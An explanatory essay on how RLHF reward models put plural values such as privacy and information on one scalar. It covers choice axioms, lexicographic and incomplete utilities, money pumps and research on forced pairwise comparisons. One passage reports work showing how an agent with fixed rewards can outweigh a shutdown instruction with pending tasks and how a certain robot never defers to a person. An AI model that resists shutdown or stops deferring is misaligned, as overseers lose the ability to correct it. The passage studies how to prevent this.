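# Scalar reward models and plural values: how training puts different values on one scale, and what the alternatives preserve

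## Reward models, incommensurable values and a worked case

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it mainly for large language models, the text-generating systems behind chat assistants. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their comparisons to score any response. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. In the standard version, the score is a scalar, or single number.

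Someone who compares two responses may care whether the answer is useful, whether it is true, and whether it exposes another person's private life. A scalar reward has to represent all of these with a single number. Philosophers and some computer scientists object that these values have no common scale and that a scalar reward forces one on them. Engineers have built alternatives, including reward models with a separate output for each value and rules that combine the outputs by weights, limits or strict priority. How much such alternatives can preserve depends on how a score is produced and on what it means for two values to have no common scale.

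### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents. Developers then usually train it on good answers to sample questions. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the next stage, which uses human feedback.

Training a reward model starts with comparisons between responses. In one example, a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The other advises the student to plead a busy week and let the professor deal with it. A labeler compares the two and picks the first, and the data set records which response won but not why. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert explains that this format is appealing because people can often tell which of two answers is better long before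 they could write the better one, and because many questions have no correct answer to train on. He adds that almost every developer reduces the judgments to pairs of chosen and rejected responses.

The second step fits the reward model. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons, which gives the probability that a person prefers response 1, with score r₁, to response 2, with score r₂:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

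Only the difference between the scores matters. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 percent probability of being chosen; a lead of one point raises the probability to about 73 percent, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from an older theory of choice, in which a person perceives the reward of each option plus some random noise and chooses the option with the larger total. The theory assumes that a person can rank every pair of options and does so consistently. It can explain disagreement between labelers, or a change in one labeler's choice from one day to another, only as noise.

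The third step trains the assistant, which researchers call the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Training maximizes the policy's average score minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the starting model. The ideal solution multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With β at 1, a one-point lead multiplies a response's odds relative to a rival by about 2.7. With β at 0.1, the same lead multiplies them by about 22,000. Small differences in score can therefore largely determine which responses the assistant produces.

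Two responses with the same score get the same factor, even if one scores well because it is informative and the other because it is discreet. According to Lambert, a single score compresses helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the labeler's psychology and culture and the interface used for the comparison.

### Incommensurable values and incomparable options

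In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, the philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes two ideas that people debating AI often confuse. Two things are incommensurable when no cardinal unit measures the value of both. Cardinal units, such as the gram or the dollar, show how much larger one amount is than another, not just which is larger. Two things are incomparable when no comparative relation, such as "better than", "worse than" or "equally good", holds between them.

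Chang's example is justice and mercy. Even if, as is plausible, no unit measures both, it can still be possible to rank a just act against a merciful one. A state policy of proportional punishment does more for the state's political legitimacy than a traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a parking ticket. These two bearers of the values are therefore clearly ranked with respect to political legitimacy. Chang insists that every comparison needs such a respect, which she calls the covering consideration.

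The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek geometry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) gives the example of a square's diagonal, which is plainly longer than its side, although the Greeks, who did not recognize irrational numbers, could not state exactly how much longer. Things that nobody can rank have no common unit, but as this example shows, things without a common unit can sometimes still be ranked.

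Writers use "incommensurable" in different senses. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz applied it to options that are neither better nor worse than each other nor equally good, and *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) does the same. In Chang's vocabulary, none of the three standard relations holds between such options, which leaves open whether they are incomparable.

The main evidence that such options exist is the small-improvement argument. Raz imagined a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinetist, where neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a legal career with slightly higher pay would be better than the musical one. Most people who consider the case do not think the raise settles the matter, so the original careers were not equally good. No assignment of single numbers can reproduce this view, because if both careers scored 7, the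 better-paid legal career would score slightly higher, say 7.1, and so rank above the musical one.

Philosophers disagree about what the argument establishes. Some hold that "better" is vague in such cases, so one career may be better than the other, or equal to it, but it is indeterminate which. Others say that one of the three relations holds and the person does not know which; Wang describes this as a minority position. Chang proposes a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par. She supports it by comparing the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and they work in such different fields that "equally creative" sounds wrong too. She then imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to a hack. The hack is clearly less creative than Mozart, so those two are comparable. A small improvement in one respect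 should not make a comparable pair incomparable, and if no single step up the line does, then Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart as well.

Which of these answers is right matters for a reward model. If labelers are merely ignorant, a correct score exists, and better data might bring the model closer to it. If "better" is vague, several scorings are equally defensible. If the options are on a par, equal scores misrepresent them. This mistake matters in practice because people may treat a tie as a reason to toss a coin. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that two options being on a par can never justify a coin toss. Wang is less strict and sees nothing wrong with picking arbitrarily between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona.

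### The charge against a single reward

Spizzirri (2026) writes in *The Specification Trap* that "aggregation requires commensuration". Commensuration means putting different values on one scale, so that an amount of one equals an amount of another. He objects that labelers hold different and often incompatible values, yet the reward model must merge their choices into one signal. In practice it does this by majority vote or averaging, which settles real conflicts by how many labelers are on each side. He follows Isaiah Berlin, the philosopher most closely associated with value pluralism, in holding that there are no right weights for combining these values.

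The first half of that argument is too hasty. A majority vote requires only that each voter have a ranking, not that they share a unit of value, and Chang's justice-and-mercy case shows that people can rank without a unit. But RLHF goes further than a vote, because the Bradley-Terry formula converts the share of labelers on each side into a difference between scores, and training then adjusts the policy according to the size of that difference. Other things equal, a 73-to-27 split on a pair becomes a gap of about one point, whether the 27 were careless or were defending somebody's privacy. Spizzirri has a case here, although the unit measures how predictably people choose and becomes a measure of worth only when training maximizes it.

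Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the problem arises within a single person, because "utility representations neglect the possible incommensurability" of human values. In their example, someone must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country with material security and no political freedom. That person may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them, and a scalar reward cannot represent this state. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, also relies on the assumption that a scalar reward can represent a person's preferences, so dropping the reward model does not remove the difficulty.

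Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept that utility functions can approximate people's preferences and are useful because they are compact. They would keep reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values. For modeling human decisions more generally, they propose three separate stages: evaluate the options on each value, make the results comparable where possible, then decide. The second stage may leave some pairs of options unranked.

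Chang has made a similar criticism of AI design as a whole. According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang told an Oxford audience in February 2025 that designers assign weights to their criteria, look at the outputs and adjust the weights until the results seem acceptable. She said that a machine built this way, when comparing two options, can only return one, the other, or a tie. An essay in the New Statesman (2021) makes the point with more everyday examples, saying that no shared unit measures both the pleasure of playing with a puppy and the joy of holding one's newborn child.

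Wang agrees that a single reward function presupposes a complete ranking, but finds Chang's version of the argument underspecified because she doesn't say which AI systems she means and overlooks what is peculiar to language models. A language model trained with a scalar reward can still write that a choice is hard and lay out both sides, but the reward scores that response on the same scale as one that simply picks a side.

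### Three answers to a journalist

The law also protects some of the values that compete in an assistant's answers. Human rights law treats certain rights as absolute, most clearly freedom from torture, so no public interest can justify infringing them. It treats others, including privacy and freedom of expression, as qualified, so a state may restrict them by law if the restriction is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim.

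Suppose that a journalist asks an assistant about a private person. The request sets freedom of expression, which covers seeking and passing on information, against the person's privacy. Both rights are qualified, so neither wins automatically. The assistant could give any of three responses, with scores from 0 to 10 on each value:

| Response | Information value | Privacy protection |
|---|---|---|
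| A: full profile with home address | 10 | 1 |
| B: facts about the person's public role only | 5 | 5 |
| C: refusal | 1 | 10 |

The numbers are invented, and using them requires assumptions even before anyone combines them. A 5 for privacy implies that privacy comes in amounts, and that the step from B to A, which reveals the home address, loses four fifths as much privacy as the step from C to B. Someone could reasonably deny that privacy has a unit, even when it is considered on its own. Both columns run from 0 to 10 by convention, which does not make a point of privacy worth a point of information.

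An editor asked what a responsible newsroom assistant should do might still rank B above A without hesitation and without any unit in mind, much as Chang ranks the punishment policy above the unwritten parking ticket. She could find A and C harder to compare. Suppose she judges neither better, and someone then improves the refusal slightly by adding an explanation of how reporters usually seek comment. If she still judges neither better, she did not consider A and C equal, and a reward model that gave them the same score would misrepresent her judgment.

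A scalar reward still has to place all three responses on one scale. Going from C to B trades 5 points of privacy for 4 of information, and going from B to A trades 4 for 5. Whatever scores the reward model assigns, they imply whether each trade is worth making.

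## Deciding whether one number can represent the values at stake

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a single number can represent a person's preferences among gambles, meaning options whose outcomes are uncertain but have known probabilities. Their theorem suits reward models well because the consequences of a response are uncertain and training maximizes an average score.

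### Four conditions for a single utility

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) sets out the theorem's four axioms, which are conditions on preferences. For example, an editor might judge three answers to the journalist: the full profile (A), the public facts (B) and the refusal (C).

- Completeness: given any two gambles, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
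- Transitivity: if B is at least as good to her as C, and C at least as good as A, then B is at least as good as A.
- Independence: if she prefers B to A, she also prefers a coin toss between B and C to a coin toss between A and C.
- Continuity: if she ranks B first, C second and A last, then some gamble between B and A is exactly as good to her as C.

Her preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function gives each outcome one number so that ranking all gambles by expected utility matches her own ranking. Her preferences determine these numbers except for the zero point and the unit, which can be chosen freely, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit use different zero points and units for temperature.

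The scale comes from her attitude to risk. Suppose she ranks the responses B, C, A, and we set the utility of B at 1 and of A at 0. The utility of C then depends on how large a risk of publishing the full profile (A) she would accept to get the public facts (B) instead of a refusal (C). If she would accept at most a 2 percent risk, C has a utility of 0.98. This puts all three responses on one scale without requiring a unit of privacy or of information.

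### Strict priority and small risks

Some people would reject continuity where the harm is grave. Suppose the person in the profile is hiding from a violent former partner, and the editor will not accept even a small risk of revealing the address for a more informative answer. No gamble between B and A is then exactly as good to her as the refusal. Any chance of A makes the gamble worse than the refusal, and a gamble with no chance of A is just B, which she prefers to the refusal. Shakerinava and colleagues call this condition Safety First.

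Preferences like hers still have a numerical form. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954, in a theorem that Shakerinava and colleagues restate, that anyone who satisfies the other three axioms ranks gambles by a list of utilities in strict order of priority, called lexicographic order. The second utility counts only between gambles that tie on the first, just as the second letter of a word matters in a dictionary only when the first letters match. Adding any multiple of the first utility to the second leaves the ranking unchanged, but adding a multiple of the second to the first can change it. So if safety comes first and helpfulness second, a difference in helpfulness has a fixed meaning only between equally safe options.

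A developer might try to give privacy strict priority over helpfulness in a scalar reward by using a large weight. For example, a response could earn 1,000 points for avoiding a privacy violation and 0 to 10 points for helpfulness. The least helpful response without a violation would score 1,000 and the most helpful response with one would score 10, so this reward ranks outcomes as strict priority would when those outcomes are certain.

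Now add risk. A safe but useless refusal scores 1,000. A response with the full 10 points for helpfulness and a probability p of violating someone's privacy has an expected score of 1,000(1 − p) + 10, which is higher than 1,000 whenever p is below 1 percent. The scalar accepts any risk below that for the full gain in helpfulness. Raising the weight lowers the threshold but never brings it to zero:

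| Weight on avoiding a violation | Break-even risk for 10 points of helpfulness | Expected violations per million responses at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A fixed bonus for obeying a shutdown instruction can fail even when nothing is uncertain. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider an agent that receives the instruction while it still has tasks to finish. Enough tasks will outweigh any fixed bonus. At 10 points a task, 101 tasks are worth more than a bonus of 1,000. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 3 is no larger than infinity plus 2, so the agent can no longer tell good work from bad. They therefore use a lexicographic utility that puts the shutdown instruction first and the tasks second.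 "Non-Archimedean" in their title refers to this kind of scale, on which no number of small gains adds up to the large one.

They also raise a serious difficulty for strict priority. Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so an assistant that puts "do not kill" strictly first might never drive out to fetch a coffee. The journalist's assistant has the same problem, because almost any fact about a private person could help somebody harass them. If it ranked privacy strictly first, it would refuse nearly everything. Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown is more manageable because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot.

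For most values, then, people accept small risks, and a scalar reward that allows such risks is not wrong in principle, though its threshold may be wrong. The continuity objection applies to the few harms that people would not risk for any gain in helpfulness.

### Several utilities that must agree

The editor who cannot rank the full profile against the refusal, and does not think them equal, rejects a different axiom, completeness. Without it, a set of utilities takes the place of the single one, and one gamble is at least as good as another only if every utility in the set agrees. The economist Robert Aumann developed utility theory without completeness in 1962, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved the result for sets of utilities in 2004. Two utilities, again with invented numbers, are enough to describe the editor:

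| Response | Utility that favors information | Utility that favors privacy |
|---|---|---|
| A: full profile | 6 | 1 |
| B: public facts | 8 | 7 |
| C: plain refusal | 3 | 5 |
| C+: refusal that explains how to seek comment | 4 | 6 |

B scores highest on both utilities. C+ beats C on both, but neither refusal beats A on both or loses to it on both. The two utilities thus reproduce the pattern in the small-improvement argument. The incomplete ranking is still useful because, if B were unavailable, it would rule out C, the plain refusal, and leave a choice between A and C+.

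The developer also has to choose how to treat the options that remain, and that choice can change the outcome. Benavoli and colleagues describe one rule that keeps every option that no other option dominates, and another that keeps only the options that come first on at least one utility. Suppose the two utilities are the original scores for information and privacy. The public facts scored 5 on both, the full profile scored 10 on information and 1 on privacy, and the refusal scored 1 on information and 10 on privacy. The first rule keeps all three responses. The second keeps the full profile and the refusal but discards the public facts, which come second on both values. So a developer who keeps the values separate can still lose the compromise that a responsible editor would choose.

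Benavoli and colleagues also connect completeness with human control. In their model, a robot whose only aim is to satisfy a person's preferences can act on its own proposal, do nothing, or leave the decision to the person, who may switch it off. A person with two utilities who must always pick a winner may weigh them a little differently each time and so reverse her choices. A robot that assumes she has a single utility will see these reversals as mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the robot is also certain what her utility is, deferring to her is never its best move. If she may say that two options are incomparable, a rational person no longer looks mistaken, and deferring is never worse than the alternatives on all her utilities. These results concern idealized agents, but they give a reason to let people leave comparisons open, although the problem comes as much from the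 robot's certainty as from the forced choice.

### The reward hypothesis

The same axioms bear on a wider dispute about scalar rewards. In reinforcement learning, an agent collects rewards as it acts step by step. The reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated in 2004, holds that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a scalar reward. In "Reward is Enough" (2021), Silver and colleagues made the related claim that intelligence and all its abilities serve to maximize reward. They accepted that an agent may have many objectives but thought a scalar could represent a weighted combination of them.

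Critics answered that a scalar reward is a special case of a vector reward, which is a list of rewards, and that combining objectives in advance loses information. A self-driving car trained on one total for speed, comfort, safety and fuel has to learn again when fuel becomes expensive, while a car that has learned about the four separately can switch to new weights. Shakerinava and colleagues report that critics have also argued that scalar rewards can encourage unsafe behavior where safety is critical. The car example concerns flexibility, since a weighted total may still express what the owner wants at any one moment. Strict priority is a harder case for Silver's side, because no scalar can express that goal.

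Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, neither affirm nor refute the hypothesis. They prove that it holds exactly when preferences satisfy the four axioms and a fifth, given their assumptions about what "goals" and "sum of rewards" mean. With the first four alone, the reward for a step is the amount by which it changes the utility of everything that has happened so far, so computing it requires a complete memory of the past. The fifth axiom allows the reward to depend on the latest step only. It requires that putting the same event t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1. The utility of t followed by a history h is then

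u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the event itself.

Promises can break this rule. If an assistant has promised not to mention a user's illness, a message that mentions it may be worse than one that doesn't, even if it would have been better without the promise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give promise-keeping as an example of what such rewards cannot easily express.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the latest step, and gave efficient algorithms that find such a reward when one exists. In one of their examples, the task is to go left in one of two situations and right in the other, with either choice allowed in the first. If a reward makes both "left, then right" and "right, then left" best, then each action must be best in each situation, so "left,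 then left" is equally good. Such failures happen because the reward can't take earlier steps into account. They matter less for a chat assistant, whose reward model can read the conversation so far, so the four older axioms are the ones that matter when values conflict.

Bowling and colleagues discuss a taxi that has to balance the conflicting values of safety, punctuality and energy use. They accept that a vector reward can express more than a scalar, but note that the extra expressiveness violates at least one axiom.

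A limit on one of the values can produce preferences that violate independence. Suppose a developer wants the most useful policy that violates privacy in at most 1 percent of its responses. Policy X has a usefulness of 5 and a violation rate of 1 percent. Policy Y has a usefulness of 8 and a rate of 2 percent, which breaks the limit, so X is better. Now suppose each policy is used for half of all requests and the other half are refused, with no usefulness and no violations. The mixture with X has a usefulness of 2.5 and a rate of 0.5 percent, and the mixture with Y has a usefulness of 4 and a rate of 1 percent. Both mixtures respect the limit, so the one with Y is better. Mixing both policies with the same share of refusals has reversed the preference, which independence forbids.

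Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal and conclude that such a problem does not always express a goal in their sense. A developer who finds the limit reasonable could equally conclude that the independence axiom is too strict a requirement for goals. The theorem does not determine which conclusion is right, because it only establishes what follows from the axioms.

Psychologists have shown at length that people's behavior violates the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goals are distinct from how she pursues them. That is a fair defense of the hypothesis, but it is little help in RLHF, where the labelers' choices are the only evidence of their goals available for training the reward model.

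### Principles that form a cycle

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, criticizes complete rankings on different grounds. He draws on population ethics, the study of how to compare populations that differ in size and welfare. Philosophers in this field have proved that no complete ranking can satisfy certain plausible principles together. He presents a proof by Gustaf Arrhenius that runs roughly as follows:

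1. Some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living. Start with these happy people.
2. Make them slightly happier and add a large number of people whose lives are barely worth living. This does not make things worse.
3. Now give everyone the same welfare, slightly above that of the people just added. If that group was large enough, this does not make things worse either.
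4. Make everyone slightly happier. This is an improvement.

The result is an enormous population whose lives are still barely worth living. Steps 2 to 4 imply that it is better than the happy population, which contradicts step 1.

Eckersley argues that a system could not avoid the problem by learning its objective from people, because the same conflicting principles would guide people's choices between two options, and any complete ranking learned from those choices would violate at least one of those principles.

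Eckersley proposes that AI systems in high-stakes uses leave some comparisons open. In a cycle like this one, at least two must stay open, because transitivity would settle a single open comparison through the others. A system could also assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the n principles in a cycle, so the probabilities of violating each principle add up to at least 1. At least one principle therefore has at least a 1/n chance of being violated, or 25 percent with the four principles above. Such a system could take the action most likely to be best if that action leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask a person. Eckersley concedes that none of an undecided agent's options, such as asking, waiting or choosing at random, is ideal.

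Eckersley's argument is weaker for privacy and information than for populations. He thinks similar theorems are likely for values such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, but he doesn't prove any. Even in population ethics, some philosophers prefer to keep a complete ranking and give up a principle, for instance by accepting that enough lives barely worth living are better than a few excellent ones. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a machine while people disagree so much about it. That is a strong argument for caution, but it doesn't show that the values have no complete ranking.

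### What a utility number records

Defenders of scalar rewards can reply that critics read too much into the number. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, utility only represents preferences a person already has. The editor who would accept a 2 percent risk made no claim about the nature of privacy or information, and her 0.98 represents that preference rather than a quantity of anything.

This is a good answer to the charge that a scalar turns plural values into one substance, and it fits Chang's point that people can rank things without a common unit. But it works only if there is a ranking to record, and the editor has no ranking between the full profile and the refusal. She is not unusual in this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experimental work from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people have incomplete preferences.

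In RLHF, labelers compare a limited set of responses, and the reward model then scores many others that nobody has compared. For those responses, the scores determine the ranking instead of recording it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that AI researchers often treat rewards this way, as the source of preferences.

Differences in von Neumann-Morgenstern utility reflect the risks a person would accept, while differences in Bradley-Terry scores reflect how predictably labelers choose. Even if 98 of 100 labelers prefer the public facts to the full profile, perhaps none of them would accept a 2 percent risk of publishing the profile. Yet training maximizes the average score, which treats differences in scores as if they measured acceptable risk. The representation theorem therefore gives less support to a learned reward than to a utility function built from a person's choices between gambles.

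### Money pumps

The money pump is the best-known argument that a rational agent must have complete preferences. Suppose an assistant with the editor's preferences has drafted C+, the refusal with an explanation. A user proposes the full profile instead. The assistant ranks neither above the other, so it agrees. The user then proposes the plain refusal, and again the assistant has no preference and agrees. It now has a response that it ranks below its first draft. If it would pay a small fee to get that draft back, the user can repeat the process and collect a fee each time.

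The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published the most extensive version of this argument in 2022, according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. He first uses a money pump to defend completeness, then relies on completeness to argue for transitivity, independence and continuity. If his defense of completeness fails, his case for all four axioms is weaker.

In 2023 Thornley pointed out that an agent can escape the pump by refusing any offer it ranks below something it has already turned down. The assistant that gave up C+ for the full profile would then turn down the plain refusal, because it ranks that below C+. Petersen formalized this rule the same year and showed that it protects agents from money pumps even when their preferences are incomplete.

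The rule conflicts with a principle Gustafsson accepts, that an agent should judge a choice only by what can still happen, regardless of what it has turned down before. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the conflict counts against the principle. They add that many decision theorists don't require a person's preferences to be complete, only that any gaps could be filled consistently. The rule does have a practical drawback, which is that the agent must remember its past options. An assistant could look them up in the transcript of a conversation, but if it keeps no records between conversations, it could not follow the rule across them.

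Even if the money pump showed that an agent needs a complete ranking, any consistent way of filling the gaps would protect the agent, including one picked at random. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that a reward model has filled them as the editor would. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that a system with a complete ranking may reliably steer people toward particular careers or forms of society before they have formed any preference between them.

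## Collecting comparisons without erasing conflict

In a forced-choice task, an editor working as a labeler has to pick either the full profile or the refusal, even if she has no preference between them. The data set then records her pick the same way it would record a firm preference. Benavoli and colleagues observe that developers usually collect comparisons on the assumption that one response is always best, and give annotators no way to say otherwise.

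Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, examine what pairwise comparisons lose when the person answering holds several values at once. They find that a forced choice hides whether the person was torn or didn't care, and that comparing two responses to one request can miss values that concern how a system treats many requests.

### Evidence on each side

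Flanigan and Si describe a person by her priorities, each of which ranks whole decision rules. A decision rule assigns an output to every input, which for an assistant would mean a response to every prompt. Their running example is a runaway trolley that will hit one of two groups of people. Someone may want the rule to save as many people as possible and also to save her own family. These priorities conflict when one group contains a thousand strangers and the other contains her mother.

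When she compares two responses to one request, the model works out her state in four steps:

1. Each priority has a weight, and the weights add up to 1.
2. Each priority favors one response by an amount between 0 and 1, or favors neither.
3. The weighted amounts in favor of the first response add up to s⁺, and those in favor of the second add up to s⁻.
4. If the total, s⁺ + s⁻, is below a threshold, she is indifferent. Otherwise, if the difference between s⁺ and s⁻ is less than a set fraction of the total, she is in conflict. In all other cases she prefers the response with more evidence behind it.

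Suppose the editor gives information and privacy a weight of 0.5 each, and divide the scores from the journalist's case by 10. The full profile leads the refusal by 0.9 on information and trails it by 0.9 on privacy, which puts 0.45 on each side. Now give her two nearly identical drafts of the public facts, one more informative by 0.04 and the other more discreet by 0.04. Each side has 0.02. A third pair sets a reply that contains only the home address, with scores of 2 for information and 1 for privacy, against the refusal. With a threshold of 0.05 for the total and a fraction of 0.25, her states are:

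| Pair | Evidence for first | Evidence for second | State | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full profile or refusal | 0.45 | 0.45 | Conflict | 50% each |
| Two similar drafts | 0.02 | 0.02 | Indifference | 50% each |
| Home address only or refusal | 0.05 | 0.45 | Prefers refusal | 98% refusal |

The last column uses only the difference between the two sides, multiplied by 10, the value Flanigan and Si use in their simulations to set how consistently people answer. They prove that the Bradley-Terry model is the special case of theirs in which both thresholds are zero and each request can be scored on every priority without regard to the other requests. That case doesn't distinguish conflict from indifference, so a choice the editor would agonize over gets the same prediction as one she would barely care about when the difference is the same.

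The model keeps the two sides apart but still measures them on one scale. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that it treats all priorities as commensurable and makes no special provision for limits that a person refuses to trade at all. It also doesn't easily fit the editor's other judgments. She ranked the public facts above the full profile without hesitation, yet with equal weights the model gives the profile a slight lead, 0.25 to 0.20, and classes the pair as a conflict. Putting enough weight on privacy to produce a clear preference for the public facts also makes the refusal clearly beat the full profile, which removes the conflict between those two. To fit both judgments, the scores themselves would have to change.

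There is some evidence that people can remain conflicted about a choice. Flanigan and Si analyzed transcripts of 20 interviews, conducted by other researchers, about who should receive a donated kidney. One participant said of a choice, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Each interview contained three comparisons, and with help from a language model, they looked for signs of indecision such as hedging, self-correction and open statements of difficulty. Eighteen of the 20 participants showed at least one sign, and 8 showed signs in two or more comparisons. But people also hesitate before reaching a firm view, so these counts don't measure how often a conflict stays unresolved.

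### Values that concern many cases at once

Comparing two responses to a single request can miss a value such as equal treatment entirely. Suppose an assistant receives the same request about two private people who differ only in ethnicity, and it can answer each request with the public facts or refuse. A labeler wants it to treat the two people alike. If she sees only the request about the first person, she can't use that goal to choose between the responses, because the right choice depends on how the assistant responds to the request about the second.

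Flanigan and Si prove that a priority which cancels out in this way can't be detected from the data. Except perhaps in how noisy they are, the labeler's choices look like those of someone who shares all her other priorities but doesn't care about equal treatment. More comparisons of the same kind don't help, and neither does a better learning method.

The resulting error can be large. In one of their examples, a rule must divide two goods between two recipients, one of whom is the labeler's relative. If she puts 90 percent of her weight on leaving nobody empty-handed and 10 percent on favoring family, giving each recipient one good scores 0.95 by her own weights. A standard learner trained on her choices about one good at a time learns only her preference for family, so it gives both goods to the relative, which scores 0.10.

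Perfect cancellation requires considerable symmetry. A less symmetrical priority leaves some evidence, but a learner can draw the wrong inference from it. If the labeler wants one recipient to get 55 percent of the goods and the other 45 percent, she will favor the first recipient in each separate case, because leaving that person with nothing would be slightly worse. A learner that treats the cases as independent infers that the first recipient should get everything.

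An "undecided" button might not reveal the problem. If the labeler averages over what the assistant might do elsewhere, equal treatment provides no evidence for either response, so under the model she counts as indifferent about something she may care about deeply. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to state their priorities in words and using those priorities to interpret their comparisons. They have not yet tested this, and they note that priorities that cancel out completely require a different kind of question. For equal treatment, the obvious approach would be to show the labeler both requests side by side.

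### What forced answers cost in simulations

Some values do allow a verdict on each case separately. To test how much forced answers matter for these values, Flanigan and Si simulated a simple task, without people or language models, in which a rule picks one of five candidates. Each candidate is described by five features with random values between 0 and 1. The simulated person gives each feature a weight that reflects its priority. A learning program estimates these weights from her answers to pairwise comparisons, choosing at each step the comparison likely to be most informative. Flanigan and Si repeated every test with 40 random sets of weights.

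In the first experiment, the program assumed the Bradley-Terry model. The simulated person answered according to that model whenever she had a preference. When she was undecided, she chose in one of three ways: by tossing a coin, by following the most heavily weighted priority that could decide the case, or by picking the candidate more like herself. The losses below are shares of the gap in utility between the best and worst candidates. The average loss is taken over random cases, and the worst case is the largest loss that any set of candidates could produce.

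| How she settles undecided cases | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.5% | 21% |
| Fixed order of priorities | 1.1% | 17% |
| Similarity to herself | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small because the learned weights point in roughly the right direction, but the total error in the weights was 14 to 24 percent of the maximum possible. Under the fixed order, the program gave the top priority too much weight in 38 of 40 runs, by 0.13 on average. Under self-similarity, it shifted weight toward the person's own features in 35 of 40. These results could be acceptable to a developer who wants good typical choices, but the weights are not accurate enough to be read as a statement of what people value. The worst-case figures are also a concern wherever one bad response can expose a person to harm.

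The second experiment let the simulated person report that she was undecided. With both thresholds at 0.4, a program that used these reports had a total error below 0.05 after about 25 questions and of 0.014 after 100. A program that received forced answers still had an error of 0.16, even though those answers fitted the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, and a program that discarded the undecided answers had an error of 0.34. Forced answers did better only when the thresholds were so high that the person was undecided about almost everything.

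Reports of conflict help because they are more precise than preferences. A preference for one candidate shows only that the evidence favors it, not by how much, while a report of conflict shows that the two sides are nearly balanced, which rules out weights that would clearly favor either one.

Flanigan and Si point to two assumptions that favor reports of indecision. First, the simulated person describes her state accurately, apart from some noise, whereas real labelers might press "undecided" to save effort. Second, the program chooses its own questions, and the reports may be less useful when questions are random, as in many collections of human comparisons.

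In these simulations, the program uses the reports of conflict to help find an exchange rate. The finished rule then picks the candidate with the highest weighted sum, even when the person said she could not choose. This is a further reason for caution if the aim is to respect incommensurable values. Flanigan and Si also suggest keeping the reports as a record of where she is flexible and where she finds the choice morally hard. Whether that leaves the comparison open depends on what the developer does with the record.

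### Choosing an answer format

A data collector can record the editor's state in several ways. If she answers sincerely, her two undecided pairs produce these entries:

| Format | Full profile or refusal | Two similar drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | One of the two | One of the two |
| Choice with a tie option | Tie | Tie |
| Separate "equally good" and "cannot compare" options | Cannot compare | Equally good |
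| One question per value | Profile on information, refusal on privacy | One draft on information, the other on privacy |
| Follow-up question with a slight improvement | Still no preference | Prefers the improved draft |

Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties long before anyone trained a reward model. In the version that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, a response wins only if its lead exceeds a margin η:

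P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂ − η)))

Swapping the responses in the formula gives the probability that response 2 wins, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. With η at 0.5, responses with equal scores tie about 24 percent of the time. Davidson proposed another extension that allows ties in 1970. Liu, Ge and Zhu applied such models to reward learning in 2024 and, according to Flanigan and Si, found that ignoring ties makes learning less accurate. In both extensions, the probability of a tie depends only on the difference between the scores, so neither distinguishes the editor's conflict from her indifference.

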